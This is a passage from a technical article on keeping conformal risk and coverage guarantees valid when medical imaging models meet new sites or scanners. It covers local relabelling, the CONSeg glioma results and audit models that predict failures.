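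*Silent Failure of Conformal Risk Certificates Under Imaging-Site Shift* reports that, with the retina photographs, a classifier could tell clinical sites apart almost perfectly (ROC-AUC 1.00), and weighting left no usable threshold. Weighting is therefore better suited to a changed mix of familiar patients than to a new camera. It also can't correct for a new shared error, because it assumes that similar images fail as often as they used to.

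### Recalibrating with local labels

Labeling images from the new site avoids the need for these assumptions. If the team labels a random sample of images from the new stream, those images are exchangeable with later ones from that stream, and the original proofs apply again until the next change. For instance, Paul and colleagues brought their average miss rates back below the limit with 100 images from a new collection.

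The retinal preprint reports that six labelled images were enough to restore a valid and informative bound at both new sites. With a 15% limit, six is the smallest number for which conformal risk control can return a useful threshold. If the preprint used the standard rule, (total loss + 1)/7 ≤ 0.15, then the losses on the six images could total at most 0.05. The calibrated masks would then have missed less than 1% of vessel pixels per image on average, so they probably marked many background pixels as vessels.

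Recalibration restores the bound but not the quality of the model. Elyassirad, Gheiji and colleagues (2025), in *CONSeg*, trained one network to outline gliomas, a type of brain tumour, on scans from one hospital. They then calibrated it separately for that hospital and for another. The signal was the network's own probability at each voxel, and the target coverage was 99.8%:

| Result | Original hospital | New hospital |
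|---|---|---|
| Mean Dice | 0.863 | 0.826 |
| Calibrated threshold | 0.887 | 0.995 |
| Coverage | 99.82% | 99.77% |
| Scans flagged | 20.4% | 18.4% |
| Mean Dice, accepted scans | 0.902 | 0.864 |

Coverage barely changed at the new hospital because Elyassirad and colleagues recalibrated the threshold. A voxel counted as uncertain if its tumour score was between 0.113 and 0.887 at the original hospital, and between 0.005 and 0.995 at the new one. The researchers never applied the old threshold to the new scans, so the study doesn't show how far coverage would have fallen without recalibration.

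They flagged a scan when the ratio of uncertain voxels to voxels confidently marked as tumour exceeded a cut-off. A clustering algorithm chose the cut-off separately for each hospital, and the new hospital's cut-off was about four times as high. The share of flagged scans therefore stayed about the same, even though the accepted masks were worse. A team that recalibrates in this way can't use a steady flag rate as evidence that mask quality hasn't changed.

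The high coverage is also weak evidence about the tumours, because most voxels are healthy tissue. If a tumour fills 1% of a scan, the prediction sets could omit the true label for a fifth of the tumour's voxels and still have 99.8% coverage overall.

Calibrating a flag at a new site takes fewer labelled images when the model fails more often there. To miss fewer than 10% of failures with 95% confidence, the calibration set needs at least 29 failures, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. Collecting 29 failures takes about 97 labelled images on average if 30% of outputs fail, and 580 if 5% fail.

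Guaranteeing coverage for many classes at once takes more labels. Han and colleagues needed at least 74 new labels per class to get finite thresholds for 60 types of human action, with 90% coverage in every class and 95% confidence overall. Their prediction sets were 4.4 times as large with 79 labels per class, and 2.3 times as large with 149, as those from ordinary per-class calibration on the new data, a method that lacks the joint guarantee.

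### Training a model to predict the failures

New labels can also improve the signal. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, keep the old classifier and train a small audit model to predict when it will be wrong:

1. Label a random sample of recent data and divide it in two.
2. On one half, record whether the old model was right, and train the audit model to predict this.
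3. Use the audit model's output to adjust the old model's probabilities.
4. Calibrate prediction sets on the other half by the usual rule.

The overall coverage guarantee holds even if the audit model is poor, as long as future data resemble the recent sample. The method needs no assumption about how the recent data differ from the old.

Zhou and colleagues suggest using ensemble disagreement as an input to the audit model, along with confidence, distance from the training data and the network's internal features. A segmentation team could adapt the method by training the audit model to predict whether a mask fails, then calibrating its output as a flag. If all the models miss dark tumours from a new scanner, the audit model could learn that an empty mask on a dark scan is likely to be wrong even when the models agree, but only if the labelled sample contains enough examples of this error.

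Zhou and colleagues also describe a version with separate thresholds for inputs on which the old model is more or less reliable. If the audit model puts some inputs in the wrong group, a group's guaranteed coverage falls by (1 + α) times the share of all inputs that are misplaced, divided by the group's share of all inputs. For example, if α is 10%, the group contains 20% of all inputs, and 2% of all inputs are misplaced, the group's guarantee falls from 90% to 79%.

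Dividing the labels between training and calibration can leave too few failures for either. At a failure rate of 30%, 200 recent images would include 60 failures, or 30 for each purpose. At 5%, each would get only 5, and calibration needs at least 9 for even a 10% bound on missed failures. In that case, it makes more sense to use all 200 labels to recalibrate the existing disagreement score.
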